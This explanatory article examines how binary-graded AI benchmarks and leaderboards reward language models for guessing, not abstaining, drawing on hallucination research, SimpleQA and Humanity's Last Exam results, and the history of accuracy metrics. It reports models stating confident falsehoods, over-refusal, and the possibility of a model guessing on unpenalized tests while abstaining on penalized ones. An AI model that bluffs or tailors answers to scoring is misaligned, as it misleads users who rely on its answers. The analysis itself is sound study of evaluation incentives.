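# Why AI benchmarks reward overconfident answers: scoring, leaderboards and institutional incentives

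## What does it mean for a benchmark to reward overconfidence?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use benchmarks to compare a new model with its predecessors and rivals. The tasks may be answering multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, solving mathematics problems, or fixing bugs in real software. People usually report and rank results by a single headline score, most often accuracy, which is the percentage of tasks the model got right.

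Developers publish headline scores in a release table alongside a new model. Other organisations compile leaderboards, which publicly rank models by benchmark scores or users' votes. A leaderboard's operator decides which tests count, how much weight each one carries and how to score the answers.

Two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently on the questions that earn them no points. One may abstain, for example by answering "I don't know", while the other may state a falsehood as confidently as it states facts. Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and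 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

Later models still hallucinate. *HalluHard* (2026) is a deliberately hard benchmark of conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code. It reports average hallucination rates of 53.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking and 60.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With web search, the rates fall to 38.2% and 30.2%.

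Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so an abstention and a hallucination score the same. Kalai et al. (three authors from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech) argue that this scoring helps hallucinations persist, and that better metrics will change little until widely followed leaderboards adopt them.

### Why a guess never loses under binary grading

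Suppose a model has a candidate answer to a question, with probability p of being right. Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore earns p points on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

A guess can raise a model's score even when it is very unlikely to be right. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's own account of the research, gives the example of a model asked for the birthday of a person it knows nothing about. If it says "September 10", it has a one in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always named a date would score about ten points and give about 3,640 false answers. A model that always said it didn't know would give no false answers but score about ten points lower.

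Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never among the best responses to a question with binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. The proof is trivial, as they say. If one of the possible answers must be right, at least one has a probability above zero, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how much it knows, so it also applies to a model with a search engine whenever the search is inconclusive.

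"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two imaginary models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B has the same knowledge but guesses wherever A would abstain. B earns every point that A earns, plus points for lucky guesses, so it ranks higher. Someone who sees only the headline scores will conclude that B knows more.

Overconfidence means answering, or claiming certainty, more often than the chance of being right warrants. How often is warranted depends on how serious a mistake is, but binary grading doesn't penalize mistakes. A benchmark rewards overconfidence when a model can raise its score by giving answers that anyone who cares about errors would rather not receive.

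### What an error penalty changes

Let a wrong answer now cost L points, while a right one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. The same candidate answer earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p − (1 − p)L.

This is positive only when p(1 + L) exceeds L, that is, when p exceeds the confidence threshold t = L/(1 + L). A model should therefore answer when p is above t and abstain when p is below it.

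| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Value of an answer with p = 25% | p = 60% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0% | +0.25 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.50 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

The 25% column represents a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question. Guessing raises the expected score under binary grading but loses half a point on average at a penalty of 1. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving at a penalty of 1 but not at a penalty of 3.

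Kalai and colleagues write the rule from the other end: they choose t first and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (Their text lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. Their own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.)

The right penalty L can't be derived mathematically. A penalty of 9 suits uses where one wrong answer cancels the benefit of nine correct ones. That may be about right for drug doses, but it is surely wrong for pub quizzes. Kalai and colleagues concede that matching the penalty to real harms is impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary penalty as long as the question includes it (an open rubric).

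### Two models on the same test

SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, is a convenient test of the rule because its grading separates errors from abstentions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. To make the test hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect even if the model adds that it is unsure.

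OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, both without web access. OpenAI repeats these results in its account of the hallucination research and adds the abstention rates. The last three columns below show points per 100 questions under the penalty rule, calculated from those percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
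|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The older model scores two points higher on accuracy. With a penalty of 1, which subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones (the net score), it scores 47 points lower, and with a penalty of 3 it scores 145 lower. The two models tie at a much smaller penalty, L, where 24 − 75L = 22 − 26L, which gives L = 2/49, or about 0.04. Deducting one twentieth of a point per error is therefore enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

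Compared with its successor, o4-mini attempted 51 more questions in every hundred and got two more right and 49 more wrong. If we treat the two as a single model with two policies for when to answer, which is only roughly fair, about 4% of the extra answers were right. Under binary grading, the two extra right answers raise the score and the 49 extra wrong ones don't lower it. Even the gain of two may be too high, since OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists o4-mini at 23.4% right and 75.0% wrong on the same benchmark.

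The bottom row of the table shows that a penalty alone does not always pick out the better model. A model that never answers beats both real ones at L = 1 and at L = 3, because a penalised score is positive only if the share of right answers among attempted questions exceeds t. That share is 22 out of 48, or 46%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24 out of 99, or 24%, for o4-mini. Both are below the 50% needed at L = 1 and the 75% needed at L = 3. Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that none of the models they tested would have cleared the 90% needed at a penalty of 9.

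This result has two caveats. OpenAI's published results come from a test without a penalty for wrong answers, so the rescoring applies a rule that the models were not answering under. The question writers had also selected for difficulty. On an ordinary mix of questions, a model that never answered would give up many easy points, and its score would reflect how useless it is.

Results for five more models in the *GPT-5 System Card* show how much the ranking depends on the size of L. The larger gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, and at a penalty of 1 it leads all seven models with a score of 15. At a penalty of 3 it drops to −65, behind gpt-5-thinking-mini at −56, though it got two and a half times as many questions right. The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, got 11% right and 31% wrong and scores −82. That is level, within rounding, with the −84 of OpenAI's o3, which got 54%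 right. On a test this hard, a steep penalty favours models that often decline to answer, which may suit a hospital but is a strange way to rank general-purpose assistants.

The term "hallucination rate" can mislead because it is used for two different measures. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is more plainly called the error rate. This is 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own leaderboard, uses it for wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which gives about 99% and 33% for the same two models.

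### Overconfidence, ignorance and over-refusal

Ignorance is a shortage of right answers. Overconfidence is a failure to hold back where the right answer is missing. The two models in the worked example are about equally ignorant of SimpleQA's trivia and differ in what they do about it. An older pair makes the contrast starker. Wei and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude-3-haiku got 5.1% of the questions right, got 19.6% wrong and did not attempt 75.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% right, got 90.5% wrong and declined fewer than one in a hundred. Both are small models that know few of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini answered anyway. (Claude-3-haiku was hardly a model of self-knowledge: of the questions it did attempt, it got about one in five right.)

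A small model can in principle report its limits more accurately than a larger one. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a model that has learned no Māori can say that it doesn't know, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Such a model needs calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, and found that models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence but consistently overstated their confidence. They also asked each model the same question 100 times and checked whether the frequency of its most common answer matched how often such answers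 were correct. By this second measure, the best model they tested, o1-preview, was roughly calibrated.

Calibration is separate from knowledge. A model that is right 5% of the time and attaches 5% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated but nearly worthless. Calibration gives a model a usable p, its estimated probability of being correct. Without one, a model cannot follow the rule of answering when p is above the threshold t and abstaining when it is below, however clearly the rule is stated.

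The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it would get right more often than the threshold requires. Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, says in IBM Think, the company's magazine, that a model that says "I don't know" to every question "is not very useful either". Binary grading usefully penalizes over-refusal as heavily as any rule could, but it wrongly penalizes justified abstention just as heavily.

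A model may also refuse to answer on safety grounds. For example, it may decline to explain how to make a poison because its developer's policy forbids it, even if it knows the answer. Such a refusal doesn't show how confident the model is, but a grader with only SimpleQA's three categories would have to mark it "not attempted", the same as an honest admission of ignorance. This is rarely a problem for factual trivia, but on questions about chemistry or medicine it can make a cautious policy look like a lack of knowledge.

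### Why the authors call the problem socio-technical

Kalai and colleagues think that adding another test with better scoring is not enough to stop benchmarks from rewarding overconfidence. They call the problem "socio-technical", meaning that someone has to redesign the metric and the people who run the influential leaderboards have to adopt the new version.

They support this with a comparison to a verbal tic. Some chatbots used to open too many replies with "Certainly". One test for that habit is enough to cure it, because a model can drop the word without losing points on other tests. But a model that learns to say "I don't know" gains points on a hallucination test and loses points on every test with binary grading.

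Suppose a developer tries to maximise a model's average score on ten tests of equal size and similar difficulty, nine with binary grading and one with an error penalty of 1. If the model cannot tell which test a question comes from, a wrong answer loses 0.1 points on average, so the model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Raising the penalty on the one test to 9 would lift that threshold only to 47%. If the model can tell the tests apart, it can score even higher by abstaining when unsure on the test with the penalty and guessing on the other nine.

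This is why OpenAI asks for changes to the main, widely used evaluations and expects little from adding new ones. The calculation assumes that developers use such averages to guide their work, which needs its own evidence. Ayhan Sebin, who works on AI partnerships at IBM, takes the assumption for granted in IBM Think when he compares benchmarks to the performance targets that companies set for their staff. If the scoring rewards guesses, he says, "then the models will learn to guess". OpenAI is more careful, writing that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

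## How many widely reported tests pay for guessing?

The argument against binary grading matters in practice only if widely followed tests grade this way. OpenAI's 2025 preprint therefore includes a meta-evaluation, a review of how existing benchmarks treat uncertain answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the review in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*.

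"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines every test on four leaderboards chosen as popular. Two of them gather tests that other people wrote: HELM Capabilities, the flagship ranking of Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models project, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face stopped updating in 2025. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on their own single benchmark. HELM Capabilities has five tests and the Open LLM Leaderboard has six, with three in common, so the four leaderboards cover ten benchmarks in all.

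| Benchmark | Task | Leaderboard | Main score | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| IFEval | Writing to checkable instructions, such as a minimum length | HELM, Open LLM | Share of instructions followed | None |
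| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | HELM | Match with the reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | HELM | Ten-point rubric | Partial |
| BBH | 23 hard tasks from a larger collection | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Open LLM | Match with the reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
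| SWE-bench | 2,294 problems from real software projects | Its own | Share of fixes that pass the tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | Its own | Accuracy | None |

Nine of the ten tests use binary grading. The exception, WildBench, could still score an honest "I don't know" below a reply that contains a hallucination. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the rubric's wording and don't report testing how the grader scores abstentions, so it is only a plausible reading.

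A language model judges the answers in four of the benchmarks (WildBench, Omni-MATH, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam). Such judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which raises the average score from bluffing. If the judge accepts a share e of wrong answers, a guess with probability p of being right scores p + (1 − p)e on average. With a 10% chance of being right and a judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers, a guess scores an average of 0.145 points instead of 0.10.

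The *Nature* version, published in April 2026, covers the same ten benchmarks and finds the same single exception. It also keeps the original June 2025 snapshot of HELM Capabilities, so the review describes the tests that mattered in mid-2025.

### What a sample of ten can show

We can't infer from these ten benchmarks what share of all benchmarks use binary grading. Kalai and Zhang, who were arguing that binary grading is the norm, did not choose them at random. Even a random sample in which nine of ten tests used binary grading would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

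The sample is better evidence of which tests get attention. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and for tests closely related to two others on the list. OpenAI had published results for GPQA, IFEval, MATH, Humanity's Last Exam and a version of SWE-bench. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, covered six of the ten. None of the ten is a hallucination test. According to the same AI Index, hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community", a remark cited in OpenAI's preprint.

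One large omission from the meta-evaluation is LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Google's announcement of Gemini 3, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025), lists the model's LMArena rating before its scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. Votes are not binary grading, and the meta-evaluation doesn't examine whether voters favour confident answers.

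HELM also contains hundreds of tests beyond its flagship list, and some of them give credit for answering "I don't know". One is the Bias Benchmark for QA, which HELM's operators place on a separate safety leaderboard. One of its questions describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who likely planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The test gives credit for abstaining only on questions designed to be unanswerable, so a model gets no credit for abstaining when it is merely unsure of a fact.

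### Blind guesses and informed guesses

The count of nine also combines tests that reward guessing to very different degrees. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) separates multiple-choice tests from tests with open answers. Its multiple-choice examples are MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage. Both offer four options, so a model that knows nothing still earns an average of 0.25 points per question by choosing at random. Its open-answer examples are HumanEval, which asks for short programs, and GSM8K, which asks for numerical answers to school mathematics problems. On these tests a blind guess earns almost nothing, so guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

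Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of the questions on a test and would have to guess the rest. On a four-option test, it scores 60% if it leaves those questions blank and 70% if it guesses. On a test with open numerical answers, it scores about 60% either way, so there is little incentive to guess.

Sorting the ten benchmarks this way qualifies the "nine out of ten" figure. Three (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR) are wholly multiple-choice, and BBH and Humanity's Last Exam are partly so. On IFEval, Omni-MATH, MATH and SWE-bench, a model needs some competence before a guess is likely to score. On SWE-bench, for example, a random change to a program will almost never pass the tests, but a model with a doubtful fix should still submit it, because a wrong fix scores the same as an admission of failure. Hallucinations tend to come from this kind of partial knowledge, so open-answer tests can encourage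 them too.

Ravikumar's examples are dated, though his distinction doesn't depend on them. He says his four benchmarks are the ones that dominate leaderboards, but none is among the ten in the meta-evaluation, and leading models had passed 90% on MMLU before he wrote.

Ravikumar also points to errors in the answer keys. An audit he cites found mistakes in 6.49% of MMLU questions on average and in 57% of those on virology. On a mislabelled question, a model earns a point for repeating the labeller's mistake and none for declining to answer. Ravikumar writes that the two responses score the same, which understates the incentive to answer.

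### SimpleQA has three grades but often one headline

A benchmark can separate errors from abstentions and still end up rewarding guesses if the people who report it keep only one of its numbers. SimpleQA, the factual test from the worked example above, has separate grades for wrong answers and for questions not attempted. Wei and colleagues wanted a single headline score all the same, and they offered an F-score. This is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among the questions that the model attempted. For a model that attempts A of N questions and gets C right, it works out as

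F = 2C/(N + A).

Attempting more questions raises the denominator, so a wrong answer now lowers the score. The figures below are percentages from the SimpleQA paper, except for the net score, which is right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
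| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 9.2 | −13.6 |

GPT-4o leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 9.3 points on accuracy but by only 3.4 on the F-score. GPT-4o-mini scores higher than Claude 3 Sonnet on accuracy but lower on the F-score. The ranking of these two small models therefore depends on which score is used as the headline metric, even though the answers and grades are the same.

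The F-score still often rewards guessing. Attempting one more question, with probability p of being right, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 35% therefore gains, on average, from any answer with more than a 17.5% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and thank Adam Kalai, later the first author of the hallucination paper, for pointing it out. They consider a score with a fixed penalty for errors a sounder single-number measure.

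Many reports omit even the F-score. Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy is often SimpleQA's headline metric "despite its authors' intentions", and they cite the Gemini 3 announcement. Google claims there a record 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, its cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from the original, and presents this as progress on factual accuracy. It is unclear from that sentence whether 72.1% is plain accuracy or an F-score, though the two are nearly equal for a model that almost always answers.

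A buyer can't work out from a headline score of 72.1% how often a model answers wrongly or abstains. Kalai and colleagues ran a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro on the original SimpleQA and report an average score of 0.71 with no penalty for wrong answers and 0.43 with a penalty of 1. The difference is the share of wrong answers, about 28%, so the model abstained on roughly 1% of questions.

The missing figures are not hard to produce. The UK government publishes test code, Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, that calculates the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and not attempted, as well as accuracy on attempted questions and the F-score.

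Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks models on *SimpleQA Verified* by the share of questions they answer correctly. On its page for the test, Epoch says it prefers this measure to Google's F-score because it is easier to interpret. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so accuracy reflected willingness to answer as well as knowledge. In August 2026 Epoch began adding an instruction to every question that starts "This is a guessing game, not a test", and withdrew the older scores. Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

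This looks like a step backwards, but I would hesitate to call it that on the theory set out so far.

 

Binary grading puts a cautious model at a disadvantage if the model isn't told that a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention. With that instruction, it can guess on this test and still abstain in ordinary use without losing rank. Kalai and colleagues found this effect with the two small models from the worked example. When the prompt contained only the SimpleQA question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, by 20.6% to 16.0%. When the prompt also told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%. Epoch's ranking now compares knowledge more fairly, but it doesn't measure whether a model abstains when it should.

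### The second number of Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report both accuracy and calibration error for each model on Humanity's Last Exam. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 21.6% and 72%, and GPT-5 had 25.3% and 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are less than four points apart on accuracy but 22 points apart on calibration error, so a reader who sees only accuracy misses the larger difference.

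Announcements tend to give only the accuracy. In its passage on Gemini 3, Google reports a score of 37.5% on the exam with no calibration error alongside it. Vellum, which sells AI development tools, also gives only accuracy when it reports the result from OpenAI's release table for GPT-6 Astra, which was 57.2% with tools, compared with 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Including the calibration error in these announcements would inform readers, but it would not remove the reward for guessing, since a model can be well calibrated and still answer every question. The way the exam was built also inflates the calibration error somewhat. Its organisers kept questions that leading models had failed, and a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions will look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. This applies most directly to the older models, and less to GPT-5, which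 came out after the exam.

The exam's accuracy score rewards blind guesses. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, so guessing at random on those alone could earn up to 4.8% on the whole exam, more than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro scored.

### Release tables in late 2026

The tests at the top of release tables have changed since the meta-evaluation. Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4 compares two versions of the model, Carbon and Argon, with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Its first seven rows are two composite indices, three coding tests and two tests of operating a computer. None of the ten benchmarks from the meta-evaluation is among them.

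Each row gives one figure per model. The figures for the five individual tests appear to be ordinary success rates, and none of the seven rows counts failures that a model presented as successes. An agent that fixes software could abstain by stopping to report that it had found no reliable fix. That can save its user hours of checking, but it earns no credit under a plain success rate.

The first row, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, is the most likely to include a penalty for errors. Earlier versions of the index included AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts points for wrong answers. The table gives only the composite scores, 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, so readers can't tell how much of either score comes from knowledge and how much from not guessing.

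OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra keeps some of the older tests. In the rows that Vellum reports, Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Guessing can add little to scores this high. If a model scores 96% on a four-option test by knowing most answers and choosing the rest at random, guessing accounts for only about 1.3 points. A willingness to guess can matter much more on Humanity's Last Exam, which is also among those rows, because Astra misses more than two in five of its questions.

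None of the individual tests in these rows visibly penalizes wrong answers, though one composite may include such a penalty. The tally covers only prominent rows from two developers, so it is too small and selective to show how common such penalties are across the industry. It is consistent with the meta-evaluation's finding, which came from a largely different set of tests.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* also includes a customer's praise for the model's restraint. The head of applied research at the legal-AI company Harvey says it "surfaces unsupported assumptions". An error penalty should encourage this behaviour, but a testimonial can't be used to rank models.

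Developers do publish error counts in their longer system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gave SimpleQA errors beside accuracy, and the worked example in the previous section uses those figures. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, uses a net score. These cards differ from Google's announcement of Gemini 3 in both developer and kind of document, so the comparison doesn't show that any developer hid its error counts. At least two of the largest laboratories already collect the numbers needed for a release table that penalized errors.

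## How did plain accuracy become the usual score?

Researchers were ranking systems by the share of answers they got right several decades before language models existed. The practice comes from the common task method, in which competing groups work on the same data and a neutral party scores their output. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, both trace this method to the speech and language programmes that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded from the 1980s onward.

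### A score that funders could trust

In Liberman's account, which Donoho retells in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), American funding for machine translation and speech recognition shrank after critics in the 1960s accused researchers of making big promises with little evidence. DARPA later revived the funding but required each project to start from a published task definition and scoring program. Participants shared training data, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, held back the test data and scored everyone on it.

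A programme manager could now see whether funding was producing progress without judging the science behind each system. A research group could run the scoring program on its own machines and quickly learn whether a change had helped. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's authority and resources with making the method a norm in AI research. It also links the method to the field's move from symbolic AI, which relied on explicit rules, to machine learning.

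Speech recognition had an especially convenient score. The word error rate compares a system's transcript with a correct one of N words, and counts the words that the system got wrong (S), left out (D) and added (I):

WER = (S + D + I)/N.

Teufel (2007), in *An Overview of Evaluation Methods in TREC Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, argues that this simple, agreed measure substantially helped the field to advance. It also pays for guessing. Suppose a recogniser can't make out one word in a sentence of ten. Leaving the word out gives an error rate of 10%, a wrong word also gives 10%, and a lucky guess gives 0%. The recogniser should therefore always guess, just as a model should under binary grading. (The measure does penalise a word added where nobody spoke.)

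### Shared datasets and the rise of deep learning

Researchers outside DARPA's programmes also came to rank algorithms by their test results. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, describes how machine learning needed better benchmarks in the late 1980s. David Aha, then a graduate student, created the UCI repository, which let anyone download datasets. Researchers trained each algorithm on one part of a dataset and tested it on the rest.

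*The Benchmarking Epistemology* lists four components of such a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which researchers compared systems by accuracy. Systems had to name one of ten digits for every image, so there was no reason to give credit for "I don't know".

The ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, applied this approach to recognising objects in photographs. The organisers let each entry name five categories per photograph and counted the answer right if any matched, so entrants had every reason to use all five guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet reached an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls AlexNet the widely acknowledged starting point of deep learning's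 rise and treats 2013 as the first year of the new era.

The ImageNet result mattered because most of the field had doubted neural networks. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning. He thinks striking results on a benchmark that the community broadly understood were needed to start changing minds, and that without such benchmarks acceptance might have taken many more years.

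The best argument for a single number that is easy to compute is that newcomers with an unfashionable method could beat established groups without first winning a theoretical argument. Reviewers could see the improvement at a glance. A more elaborate score might have helped the newcomers less, since sceptics could have blamed the scoring rule for the result.

### How benchmarking came to organise the field

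The same convenience also led to what the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson called in 2024 an "epistemic monoculture", a field in which nearly everyone pursues the same kind of knowledge by the same means. As *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their argument, benchmarking favours one or a few easily measured values, such as accuracy, over a broader idea of scientific progress. If researchers can publish in prestigious venues only by beating the best accuracy so far, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

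Koch and Peterson note that methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. They attribute this partly to narrow benchmarks, which suited deep learning because larger models and more data reliably raised its scores. The size of that effect is hard to judge, because the older methods may also have faded because they did worse on tasks that people cared about. Wilson's account is compatible with theirs on how benchmarks influenced the field, but differs on whether the influence was welcome.

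In an earlier study, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch and his colleagues examined which datasets were used in machine learning papers from 2015 to 2020. They found that researchers working on a given task were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and often borrowed datasets made for other tasks. The field as a whole relied heavily on datasets from a few elite institutions.

This concentration helps entrench a scoring rule. To compare its system with published results, a group needs the same data and the same metric. If a popular dataset uses accuracy as its metric, each new paper that uses the dataset adds another accuracy figure for the next group to beat. The people who chose the metric may have given it little thought, and may have had a different task in mind.

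The comparisons are also less reliable than they look. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above leaderboard gains, cites evidence that the winning model often depends more on the choice of test set than on the methods. Random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement.

Language-model leaderboards adopted this practice and extended it by averaging results across tasks into one number. GLUE did this for nine language tasks in 2018, and the Open LLM Leaderboard later did much the same for models that anyone could submit. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* observes that scientists now use benchmarks to support claims the benchmarks weren't designed to support. Researchers used MNIST accuracy to compare methods of reading digits, but accuracy on exam questions is now often taken as a measure of the general ability of a product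 that people consult about their health, where a wrong answer can be much worse than none.

By 2023, some prominent researchers were openly dissatisfied with the usual metrics. Max Welling, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, calls solid benchmarking the key to progress but wants to move beyond the "simplistic metrics" common in academia. Researchers had by then been proposing alternatives to such metrics for two decades.

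### TREC's confidence-weighted score

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since the early 1990s, added a question-answering track in 1999. For the first three years, a system could return up to five ranked answers to each question. The system scored 1 if its first answer was right, 1/2 if the first right answer came second, and so on down to 1/5. It lost nothing by filling all five places.

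In 2002 the organisers tried to change this. Voorhees, who worked at NIST and coordinated the track, explains in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003) that in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "Don't know", so a system has to recognise when it doesn't know. Participants now gave exactly one response to each of 500 questions and ranked their responses from most to least confident. NIST's *Overview* of the 2002 track says that the new measure tested whether a system could recognise when it had found a correct answer.

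The confidence-weighted score takes the share of right answers among the first i responses, for every position i in the list, and averages these shares over all Q questions:

CWS = (1/Q) × Σ (number right among the first i)/i.

Consider two systems that each get two of four questions right but rank their answers differently.

| Order, most confident first | Share right after 1, 2, 3 and 4 answers | Accuracy | CWS |
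|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong, wrong | 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 50% | 0.79 |
| Wrong, wrong, right, right | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 | 50% | 0.21 |

Confidence-weighted scoring changed the order of real systems. Voorhees reports that a run called "exactanswer" got 54.2% of the questions right and one called "pris2002" got 58.0%, yet exactanswer had the higher confidence-weighted score (0.69 against 0.61, on Teufel's figures). It answered 19 fewer questions correctly, but its confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were correct.

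However, the score didn't reward systems for declining to answer. A system could respond "NIL", but this was a claim that the collection of news articles contained no answer, which was true of 46 of the 500 questions. A wrong NIL scored the same as any other wrong answer in the same position. A system could therefore guess whenever its guess was more likely to be right than NIL, and reduce the effect of a wrong guess by ranking it near the bottom. TREC did reward systems for identifying which of their answers were doubtful, which is necessary for abstaining well.

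The weights were also very uneven. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) object in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* that answers at the top of the list account for almost the whole score. By the formula above, a right answer in first place in a list of 500 adds about 3,400 times as much as one in last place.

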